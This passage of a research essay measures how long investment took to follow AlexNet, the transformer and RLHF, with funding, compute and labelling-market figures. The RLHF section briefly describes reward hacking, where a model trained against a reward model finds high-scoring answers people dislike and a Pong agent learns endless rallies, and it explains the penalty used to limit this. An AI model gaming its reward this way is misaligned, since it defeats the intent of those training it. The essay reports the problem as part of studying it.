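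The capital lag is therefore 37 months if Toyota's institute counts, which is the shortest figure the definition supports, or 53 months on a stricter reading that counts only Mobileye. The range doesn't depend on one unusually confident buyer, since three companies made large commitments within sixteen months of each other. The true lag may be shorter if Google's spending passed $1 billion earlier within its own research budget.

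Car companies spent such sums before the internet companies that had bid for Hinton's team did, probably because the internet companies didn't need to. They already had data centres, software engineers and huge collections of images, so a few specialists could put the method to use. A car maker had to acquire most of an AI business from outside, and its product would need years of development before anyone could trust it on the road.

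### Funding for startups

Total funding also rose after 2012. Hernandez and Brown quote figures from the AI Index's 2019 edition, which start a year earlier than the current series. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, an average of about 34% a year. Over the same period, investment through public offerings and mergers rose from $5 billion to $23 billion, or about 29% a year.

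*Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in The Economist, cites Quid's estimate that technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. That implies about $2 billion in 2010, two years before AlexNet, and average growth of about 32% a year. The two series measure different things, but together they provide no evidence that the market as a whole changed pace in 2012.

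### Computing power

Training compute changed far more than funding did. Until about 2012, the computation that AI researchers used doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law for computer chips. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) cites an OpenAI estimate that compute then began to double every 3.4 months and that the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. That is about 18 doublings, which would take a little over five years at that rate. Under the old trend, compute would have grown only about sixfold in that time.

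The estimate is based on the largest runs, so it probably overstates how fast a typical project grew. Epoch AI's researchers later used a larger set of models and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, which is still four times as fast as before 2010.

Very large training runs took several years to appear. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who made the OpenAI estimate, found that most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and that the large ones between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100. Epoch AI's researchers identify a separate class of much larger runs that began around late 2015 with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo used convolutional networks to evaluate the board, so they account for part of this growth. Ahmed and Wahed give an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo's 2017 successor, AlphaGo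 Zero, about four-fifths of what Google had paid for Hinton's company.

Funding for startups grew less than sixfold between 2012 and 2018, so more money in the field can explain only a small part of the 300,000-fold increase in compute used for the largest training runs. Developers also had better chips, ran many more of them together, and put more of their budgets into individual runs. Much of this reflected how companies like Google chose to spend money they already had. Algorithms also improved. Hernandez and Brown estimate that, with these gains included, the largest runs of 2018 had effectively 7.5 million times the compute of those in 2012.

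Google also designed its own chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit. It started the project in 2013, began using the chip in its data centres in 2015, and revealed it in May 2016. So Google began committing engineers and money within about a year of AlexNet, roughly three years before outsiders heard about the chip.

But speech recognition seems to have been the more important motive. Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its computing capacity. In 2017 they reported that convolutional networks made up only about 5% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres. The chip is therefore good evidence of an early response to deep learning, but weak evidence of a response to convolutional networks in particular.

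### Publishing and hiring

The best evidence that the contest itself changed companies' behaviour comes from research papers. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some in AI and the rest in areas such as software engineering that deep learning had affected much less. They treated the 2012 contest as a shock to the AI conferences and used the others for comparison.

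The method, called generalised synthetic control, finds a few trends that the non-AI conferences share, such as the growth of computer science as a whole. It uses each AI conference's record before the 2012 breakthrough to estimate how strongly each trend affects it. Continuing those trends past 2012 gives an estimate of how many papers a group, such as large technology firms, would have published there without the breakthrough. The effect is the actual number minus this estimate.

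After 2012, the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year than expected at each AI conference, a large increase for firms that averaged 23 papers a year at a computer science conference. The 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more than expected, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divergence partly to unequal access to computing power.

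The estimate has weaknesses. It is too high if researchers moved into AI from the comparison areas. Ahmed and Wahed also assume that the field didn't see the breakthrough coming, although Schmidhuber's contest wins and the progress in speech recognition had given some warning. And because the 44 papers are an average over the years after 2012, they don't show when the firms pulled ahead.

Hinton joined Google part-time in 2013, LeCun started at Facebook in January 2014, and Ng went to Baidu that May. MIT Technology Review reported that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were hiring many deep-learning experts, sometimes from each other. Large firms recruited 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, cited by Ahmed and Wahed. That averages 12 a year, but the period begins eight years before AlexNet,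 so it's impossible to tell from the total when departures increased.

Ahmed and Wahed also suggest that companies competed so hard for a few academics because researchers had only a limited understanding of why deep learning worked, and much of the skill came from training or years of practice. Engineers who had read the AlexNet paper could therefore still struggle to build on it.

Ordinary hiring was slower to respond. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Joe Hazell and Pascual Restrepo studied US online job advertisements from 2010 onwards, using data from the company that later became Lightcast. They found that AI vacancies were growing from the start and sped up markedly around 2015 and 2016, three to four years after AlexNet and close to the dates of the Toyota and Cruise commitments. The advertisements cover AI skills of every kind, though, so the increase can't be credited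 to machine vision alone.

### The lag on each measure

Counting from October 2012, when the organisers presented the contest results, gives the following lags.

| Measure | Event | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First money | Google wins the auction for DNNresearch | December 2012 | 2 months |
| Prominent professors leave for industry | Hinton's move to Google becomes public | March 2013 | 5 months |
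| New corporate laboratory | Facebook appoints LeCun | December 2013 | 14 months |
| Purchase of about $500 million | Google buys DeepMind | January 2014 | 15 months |
| Large-scale investment, lenient reading | Toyota commits $1 billion | November 2015 | 37 months |
| Very large training runs | AlphaGo | late 2015 | about 3 years |
| Faster growth in AI vacancies | US job advertisements | 2015–2016 | 3 to 4 years |
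| Large-scale investment, strict reading | Intel agrees to buy Mobileye | March 2017 | 53 months |

Products using convolutional networks appeared before the billion-dollar commitments. By December 2013, according to The Conversation's *Are you an expert in machine learning*, Google had used the Toronto team's technology to improve image search in Google+, its social network. Users could search their own photographs for bicycles, beaches, sunsets and thousands of other things. Google had bought the team for $44 million and could run the software in data centres it already owned. The lead time for photo search was at most fourteen months, whereas adding build time to the capital lag would have suggested more than three years.

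## How quickly did money follow the transformer after 2017?

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, 25 months after researchers at Google published the transformer. For convolutional networks, the shortest defensible capital lag was 37 months. But it is debatable whether Microsoft was betting on transformers, because OpenAI was then at least as famous for systems that played games. If the deal doesn't count, the lag is 45 months, ending with another Microsoft investment. OpenAI trained the first very large model, although Google had invented the method and could easily have afforded to do the same.

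### What the 2017 paper showed

Most leading translation systems in early 2017 used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) proposed a model that drops recurrence and relies on attention alone, which links every word to every other in a fixed number of steps, however long the sentence is.

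"Attention Is All You Need" measured translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Its larger model scored 28.4 from English to German, two points above the best earlier system, which combined several networks and used more than three times the computation. The English-to-French result is less certain because the paper gives 41.8 in its abstract and 41.0 in its text. The lower score would put the transformer slightly behind the best combined systems but ahead of every individual network. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics chips, which many university groups could afford.

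"Attention Is All You Need" showed a better and cheaper way to translate, but it gave investors little reason to think that spending a thousand times as much would produce something far more valuable. Its largest model had 213 million weights. Vaswani and colleagues noted that bigger models did better, but the gains shrank in their comparison. With the same number of training steps, going from 28 million weights to 65 million raised the translation score by 1.3 points, while going from 65 million to 168 million raised it by only 0.2.

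Training data was another limit. A translation model learns from pairs of matching sentences, which people have to write, and the German data set had only 4.5 million pairs. For future work, Vaswani and colleagues proposed applying attention to images, audio and video, but they didn't mention much larger language models.

### How researchers learned that size pays

In June 2018 OpenAI got around the shortage of paired sentences with GPT-1, a transformer that first learned to predict the next word in ordinary text and needed only a modest amount of labelled data for each task after that. Google's BERT followed in October and learned to predict hidden words instead of the next word. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, could write several coherent paragraphs. It could also attempt tasks for which it had no labelled examples, though often badly. On one general-knowledge test, it answered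 only 4% of the questions correctly.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) traces the growth of language models from about 100 million weights in GPT-1 to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 and 17 billion by early 2020, with improvements at each step.

In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers put numbers on those improvements. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and measured the loss L, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When data and computation were plentiful, they found that

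L = (N₀/N)^0.076,

where N is the number of weights and N₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the number of weights therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. A similar formula for training compute has an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the compute, spent in the best way, cuts the loss by about 11%.

These gains were small for the money but very regular. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A developer could train small models, extrapolate the trend and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending most of any extra compute on model size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about five times as large.

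A lower loss is not itself a product, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities an 11% reduction would bring. GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues described in May 2020, gave a much better idea of what a larger model could do. It had 175 billion weights, ten times more than any earlier model of its kind. A user could include a few worked examples of a task in its input, and the model would continue the pattern without further training. On a trivia test, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was a record, even compared with models trained specifically for such questions.

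Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions and found that larger models usually gained more from the examples. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the 6 × N × D rule, roughly 14,000 times as many as the larger 2017 transformer needed.

### Google Search and Microsoft's worry

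Google was using transformers well before GPT-3. The earliest good evidence is *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), an email that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates on June 12, 2019. Scott wrote that BERT-like models had just raised Google Search's score by ten percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked. Google announced its use of BERT in search that October, at least four months later. We don't know how much Google spent, so we can't use this deployment to date a billion-dollar commitment.

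Researchers with eight graphics chips could train and study a transformer from June 2017, and a product with billions of users relied on one by June 2019. That gave them a rough lead time of two years, although the models available to study were tiny by later standards.

Scott reported that Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version of the larger BERT model, with 340 million weights, because its infrastructure wasn't good enough, even though Google had published the design. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that. Scott estimated that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning, and said the gap had made him "very, very worried".

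Confino (2024), writing in Fortune, probably overstates the role of this exchange by crediting it with starting Microsoft's AI investment. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this", so he already favoured the deal. The companies announced it less than six weeks later.

### Was Microsoft betting on transformers?

The public statements suggest that Microsoft was betting on more than transformers. In its announcement of July 22, 2019, OpenAI (2019) listed one advance in AI for each year since 2012, including image recognition, board games, robotic control and, for 2019, writing text, but didn't mention transformers. Microsoft (2019) gave a similar list and said the $1 billion would support work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to master many fields. A Reuters report, *Microsoft to invest $1 billion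 in OpenAI* (Nellis, 2019), gave a robotic hand as an example of OpenAI's research.

Private records point more towards language. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The documents show that in 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive called the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. In early 2018 Microsoft's head of AI research said he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI.

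By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind. He wrote that he had dismissed the leading laboratories while they competed at game-playing stunts, but took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own models, but Nadella and Scott chose OpenAI. Nadella later testified that they did so because OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models looked more promising than other approaches.

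Nadella testified after transformers had succeeded, when he could easily have remembered the bet as more precise than it was. Scott's email is better evidence because he wrote it before the deal. But much of it is redacted, and the language model he discusses in detail is Google's.

OpenAI had also changed its structure since Microsoft refused to pay for Dota. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could sell stakes to investors, with a cap on their profits. Microsoft also got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make most of its money from supplying that computing. OpenAI would have needed computing for almost any kind of AI.

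Language models seem to have persuaded Microsoft to invest in OpenAI when it did, but the deal's stated purpose did not depend on them. OpenAI could have switched to another method and still been doing what Microsoft had paid for. The deal therefore counts as large-scale investment in language models only on a lenient reading.

Microsoft's second commitment is a clearer case. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, after OpenAI had published GPT-3 and licensed it to Microsoft. Quartz (2026) also gives the amount as $2 billion. The companies didn't disclose this deal until January 2023, when Microsoft announced a much larger one, so anyone relying on public information would have measured the strict lag as 67 months instead of 45.

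The choice of demonstration matters as much as the choice of deal.

| Demonstration | Date | Months to Microsoft's first deal (July 2019) | Months to its second (March 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer paper | June 2017 | 25 | 45 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 13 | 33 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 5 | 25 |
| Scaling laws | January 2020 | −6 | 14 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | −10 | 10 |

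The 2017 paper is the right starting point under the definition, since it reported the first public result in which a transformer clearly beat existing systems. BERT is probably a better starting point for judging how fast Microsoft reacted, because Microsoft tried to copy that model and failed to do so quickly.

The negative numbers arise because Microsoft's first investment helped to produce GPT-3. According to GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony, the two companies built their first AI supercomputer within six months of the deal, and OpenAI used it to train the model. That was quick compared with the largest data centres now, which take about two years to build. Microsoft invested before the best evidence for doing so existed, which is unavoidable when a method's value appears only at large scale.

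No earlier purchase or funding round was as clearly a response to the transformer, so the first money may also have taken about two years to arrive, compared with two months for AlexNet. The difference probably has more to do with where the inventors worked than with how impressed anyone was. Hinton and his students were academics whom companies could compete to hire, while nearly all of the transformer's inventors already worked at Google, which could develop their idea from its own budget without a transaction visible to outsiders.

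### The new companies

Startup investors took longer, and most waited until after GPT-3. Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer paper's eight authors, co-founded Cohere in 2019 to sell language models to businesses. Cohere raised $40 million in September 2021 and $125 million in February 2022. Two of his co-authors, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, helped found Adept, which raised $65 million in April 2022 to build models that operate software.

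Anthropic raised far more. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, who had all worked on both the scaling laws and GPT-3. The company raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of the second round came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses, so the round is weak evidence of what ordinary technology investors thought.

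These five rounds add up to $934 million, slightly less than Microsoft's first investment. Before ChatGPT, large-scale investment in transformers outside the technology giants' own budgets therefore depended heavily on Microsoft, and the lag of 25 or 45 months might have been much longer if Scott and Nadella had listened to Gates. The convolutional network's range didn't depend on one buyer like this.

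### What training cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated costs for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models with the most training compute when it was released. Because chips remain useful after a training run, the researchers charged each run only for the value its chips lost during training, assuming that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips arrive. They then added the costs of networking and electricity.

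On this measure, the cost of training a leading model grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. A check using the prices that cloud companies charge to rent chips gave an average cost roughly twice as high but nearly the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year.

The trend can't show how industry responded to the transformer, because it starts before the 2017 paper, fits one growth rate to the whole period, and includes game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaZero. It does show how expensive competing became. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run for GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy, but that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, almost the threshold for large-scale investment.

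Epoch AI's current figures cover language models and show faster growth. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, while training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. These rates imply that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year, so most of the growth has come from higher spending and the rest from cheaper computing.

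If training costs grew 2.4x per year from GPT-4's $40 million, a training run would cost a billion dollars around the end of 2026. At 3.5x per year, it would cost that much in autumn 2025. Spending may have accelerated, but the difference between the two estimates doesn't prove it, because they also cover different models and years.

### How GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, examines GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't publish the result until December 2021. Cottier estimates that it could have published about nine months sooner. Outside researchers couldn't download an equally good model until May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, when Meta released OPT-175B, which it had built to replicate GPT-3.

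| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, with experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The estimates for GPT-3 are rough, with a 90% confidence interval of $15 million to $130 million for the total cost. But the fall in cost is so large that most errors in the estimates would not erase it. Meta had newer chips, up to six times as efficient, and could use software and advice that others had published since 2020. A later finding about training would have reduced the cost further. DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers should train smaller models on more text than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. Cottier estimates that this would cut the computing cost of matching GPT-3 by about two-thirds.

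Computing power was the main obstacle for most groups, followed by finding people with the right experience. Cottier estimates that with $10 million for computing, a group would need about four engineers with two years' combined experience of training models with at least a billion weights. A $2 million budget would leave so little room for error that only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and equipment to succeed. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, had tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of the study. Cottier was 85% confident that no university group, small company or government laboratory had publicly built a comparable model alone in those two years.

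The cost of staff is less clear. In 2022, Cottier used a model to estimate that computing cost 16 times as much as labour for a typical project. In the 2024 paper, he and his colleagues estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B and two later models. The later estimate includes equity given to employees and counts only the value that hardware lost during development, both of which raise labour's share of the total.

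The 23 months mattered more to safety researchers than the seven. Users approved by OpenAI could look for bad outputs by sending text to GPT-3 over the internet, but studying how the model produced those outputs required its weights. After OPT-175B came out, Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could run a model of this kind themselves.

### Why Google did not go first

In late 2019 Google researchers trained T5, a transformer with 11 billion weights, seven times as many as GPT-2. But they still trained it further on labelled data for each task, as with BERT. OpenAI instead tried making GPT-3 so large that a few examples in the prompt might be enough for it to do a task.

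Money can't explain the difference. Google had bid $44 million for Hinton's three-person company in 2012, close to the estimated $49 million for all of GPT-3's computing. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but hadn't realized how useful such models would be or how predictable the benefits of scaling were. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, only seven months after OpenAI showed what was possible, which supports this conclusion. But DeepMind may have started before the GPT-3 paper, in which case it needed less persuading than the dates suggest.

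Google's existing business probably mattered as well. A model the size of BERT could improve search results immediately. A model 500 times larger would have cost far more to run on each query, and its fluent mistakes could have damaged a product people trusted for facts. OpenAI had no such product, and it said in 2019 that it planned to cover its costs by licensing its technology, so it needed a model impressive enough for other companies to pay for.

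Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another group would have made one of these discoveries within about six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. If so, Google's lack of interest delayed very large models by less than its early lead would suggest.

Most other organisations reacted even less. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had argued early that scaling would work, recalls in the 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that people scoffed at the GPT-3 paper. They thought it wasteful to train so large a model for moderate gains on standard tests. Gwern says opinion changed over the next six months as people saw what the model could write. This agrees with Cottier's finding that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the development of similar models.

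By 2022, several organisations had built their own versions, and Google and DeepMind had made scaling a priority. Gwern nevertheless thought most deep-learning researchers still had no interest in scaling, and many were hostile to it. Gwern attributed this partly to the distraction of the pandemic and a shortage of graphics chips. Most people also judged AI by free tools such as automatic video captions, which were years behind the best laboratory models.

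As an advocate of scaling, Gwern had reason to remember the sceptics as more numerous and more foolish than they were. In the same essay, Gwern predicted that large companies would remain too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models over the next two years, and later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction.

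## How quickly did money follow reinforcement learning from human feedback?

RLHF and the transformer both appeared in June 2017. Money took 25 or 45 months to follow the transformer, depending on which of Microsoft's first two investments in OpenAI is counted. It took 83 months to follow RLHF, if we count from the first billion-dollar commitment to a company that sells human feedback, the $1 billion that investors put into the data-labelling company Scale AI in May 2024. If we instead count Microsoft's much larger investment in OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT, the lag is 67 months. RLHF needed very little money, and it was of little use for language until someone had built a large transformer to apply it to.

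### How RLHF works

The best-documented early version is the one OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, a form of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reinforcement learning. Second, people rank several answers, and a reward model learns from their rankings. Third, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

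The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the reward model's score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The training error is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chooses B. Training then moves the two scores in proportion to how wrong the prediction was, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the surprising choice changes the reward model almost three times as much as the expected one. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

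In the third step, the reward model only approximates what people like, so a language model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well but that people would dislike. To limit this, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score, β × ln(p_new/p_old), where p_old is the probability that the supervised model would give an answer and p_new is the probability that the model in training would. If β were 0.1 and training had made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty would be about 0.46, so making the answer that much more likely would be worthwhile only if it scored at least 0.46 higher than the alternatives.

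### Backflips and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, not to language. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of the program's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. The program had no access to the game's score and had to learn its goal from these choices.

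On eight simulated robot tasks, the program nearly matched one trained on the true score after 700 comparisons. On the seven Atari games, which were harder, it used 5,500 comparisons and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some but did worse on others. It never got past the first level of Q*bert. The most persuasive result involved backflips, because anyone could recognise a good one but nobody knew how to write a formula for it. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do them and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

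Christiano and colleagues also found an early example of the failure the penalty is meant to limit. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies.

Repeating an Atari experiment would have cost about $61: $25 for a day of computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. Safety researchers could therefore study RLHF from the day of publication, with less equipment than they needed for a transformer. There was no market for simulated robots that could do backflips, so investors had less reason to be interested.

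It is debatable whether this was a demonstration in the sense used here, because on most tasks with a known score the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. It was clearly better only on tasks without a score. A reader who requires a clear success on a commercially useful task would measure the delay from InstructGPT, which came almost five years later.

### From games to language

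The researchers had intended to move to language much sooner. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that a colleague helped build a prototype in mid-2017 using a recurrent language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano then hoped to finish a version with better language models in the first half of 2018, but it took about two and a half times as long as he had hoped.

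Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018. In 2019 this team used human preferences to train language models to continue a text in a given style and to summarise articles. A follow-up project in 2020 focused on summaries and, in Christiano's view, improved the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products.

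To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork. They ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model learned from between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, whereas the backflip took 900.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the largest model the same training, contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time in comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the trained model's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

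The judges were mostly the people whose rankings had trained the model, which could have inflated the results. But a separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. A more serious limit was that InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. Another was that it followed instructions better even when they were harmful, and produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to.

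For a business, the paper's most interesting result was probably that RLHF could make a model with 1.3 billion weights more useful than one with 175 billion. A model with 135 times fewer weights is far cheaper to run, so in this respect RLHF was a substitute for capital.

### Less than 2% of the computing

GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second). For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together 1.8% as much. If GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, as Cottier estimates, these two steps would have cost a little over $200,000. That estimate excludes the reward model, failed experiments and the contractors' pay.

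Training compute is therefore almost useless for dating the response to RLHF. If every laboratory had adopted the method on the same day, the records would hardly have changed. The $1 billion threshold is a poor fit too. At a ratio of 1.8%, a developer would have to spend more than $50 billion on a model's original training before its RLHF computing reached $1 billion. (The ratio comes from a single early model, and developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning of other kinds.)

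Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. Developers went on to do both, and most of their spending on human feedback went to people rather than chips.

### What laboratories pay for human data

The most direct measure of demand for RLHF is what developers pay companies that recruit and manage labellers. Scale AI and Surge AI are the two largest such companies for which revenue figures exist. Vinn and Hu (2025) report in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* that Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale took in $870 million. Weinberg and Huang report in *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale* that Scale had told investors to expect more than $1 billion.

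Surge's revenue is a better guide than Scale's to spending on language models. According to *Surge AI*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, Surge's growth came mainly from about a dozen leading AI laboratories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Scale started in May 2016, a year before the RLHF paper, and originally labelled other kinds of data. It still has a separate subsidiary, Remotasks, for computer vision and self-driving cars, according to the encyclopedia article *Scale AI*. Some of Scale's revenue is therefore a late effect of convolutional networks.

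Even Surge's $1 billion includes money paid for work other than preference comparisons, such as writing example answers, testing finished models and designing difficult problems. None of these companies publishes a breakdown, so the share for preference data is unknown. The safest conclusion is that laboratories were spending more than $1 billion a year on human data for language models by 2024, about seven years after the 2017 paper.

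Venture funding rounds can also be a misleading guide to when this market grew, because they leave out the early growth of Surge, its largest seller. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, a former Google and Meta engineer, built the company without outside investors and first sought their money in mid-2025.

Scale, by contrast, raised $1 billion in May 2024 in a round led by the venture firm Accel. This appears to be the first time a commitment to a business selling human feedback met the threshold. Scale also does other kinds of work, however, so the round is an imprecise measure of the response to RLHF.

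In June 2025 Meta alone spent far more, buying 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The deal valued the company at about $29 billion, but Meta was also paying to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who left to lead Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. His move doesn't seem to explain most of that valuation, because a sale of employees' shares earlier that year had already valued Scale at around $25 billion, and the deal's figure was only about a sixth higher.

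OODA Loop's *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* reports that Google, which was Scale's largest customer, and OpenAI then planned to leave because they worried that Scale's work for them could reveal their research priorities to Meta. Scale's new chief executive shifted investment from labelling towards helping companies and government agencies build their own AI applications. Forbes gives Scale's 2025 revenue as just under $1 billion, but by then revenue was an even worse measure of spending on preference data.

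Mercor grew faster. It began in 2023 as a hiring tool and became a supplier of experts who train and evaluate models. In October 2025 it raised $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion. The $350 million is below the threshold for large-scale investment, and the valuation doesn't count toward it because it estimates the worth of the whole company rather than the amount invested. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced a $750 million raise at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026, which also falls short of the threshold.

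Its revenue is easier to interpret. Revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it (roughly $560 million) from developers of AI models, according to a financial document obtained by the news site The Information and reported in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*.

But demand has been moving from labels to complete tasks, simulated environments and programs that check answers, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 硅星人Pro. Chinese developers reportedly pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, roughly $150 to $440, for a single record of how someone used an application. A preference comparison in the 2017 experiments cost less than a cent. The market for human data can therefore keep growing while preference comparisons become a smaller part of it.

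### From 40 contractors to millions of sign-ups

Paid annotators are the clearest sign of hiring in response to RLHF, but ordinary employment data exclude nearly all of them. InstructGPT used about 40 annotators. Sacra estimates that Surge has roughly 50,000 contractors and 130 full-time employees, so counting only employees would leave out more than 99% of its workforce.

TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* gives Mercor's own figure of more than five million experts in its network. Most of them can't be working much. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, or some $410 million in the first half of 2026, which would be about $80 each if divided among everyone in the network. The five million figure is probably a better measure of sign-ups than of how many people have work.

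The work also requires more knowledge than it used to. The contractors who judged Atari clips got one or two sentences of instructions. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors a screening test and detailed guidelines, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Mercor now recruits lawyers, doctors and researchers with doctorates. As models improve, fewer people can tell which of two answers is better, and those who can are more expensive.

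### Two papers from the same month

The transformer paper and the RLHF paper came out within weeks of each other, so the same investors could have read both, and they faced the same interest rates. The methods and what people could do with them, rather than the economy, must therefore explain why Microsoft had invested twice in large language models by March 2021 while nobody had made a comparable investment in human feedback. The economy may explain some of the later delay, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022.

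The transformer was immediately useful for translation and soon for search. It also improved predictably with size, which gave companies a reason to spend more. RLHF had no obvious customer in 2017 and cost almost nothing to try. It also depended on the transformer, as the failure of the recurrent prototype suggests. Part of RLHF's lag was therefore spent waiting for the transformer to mature, and the length of the lag depends heavily on the starting point chosen.

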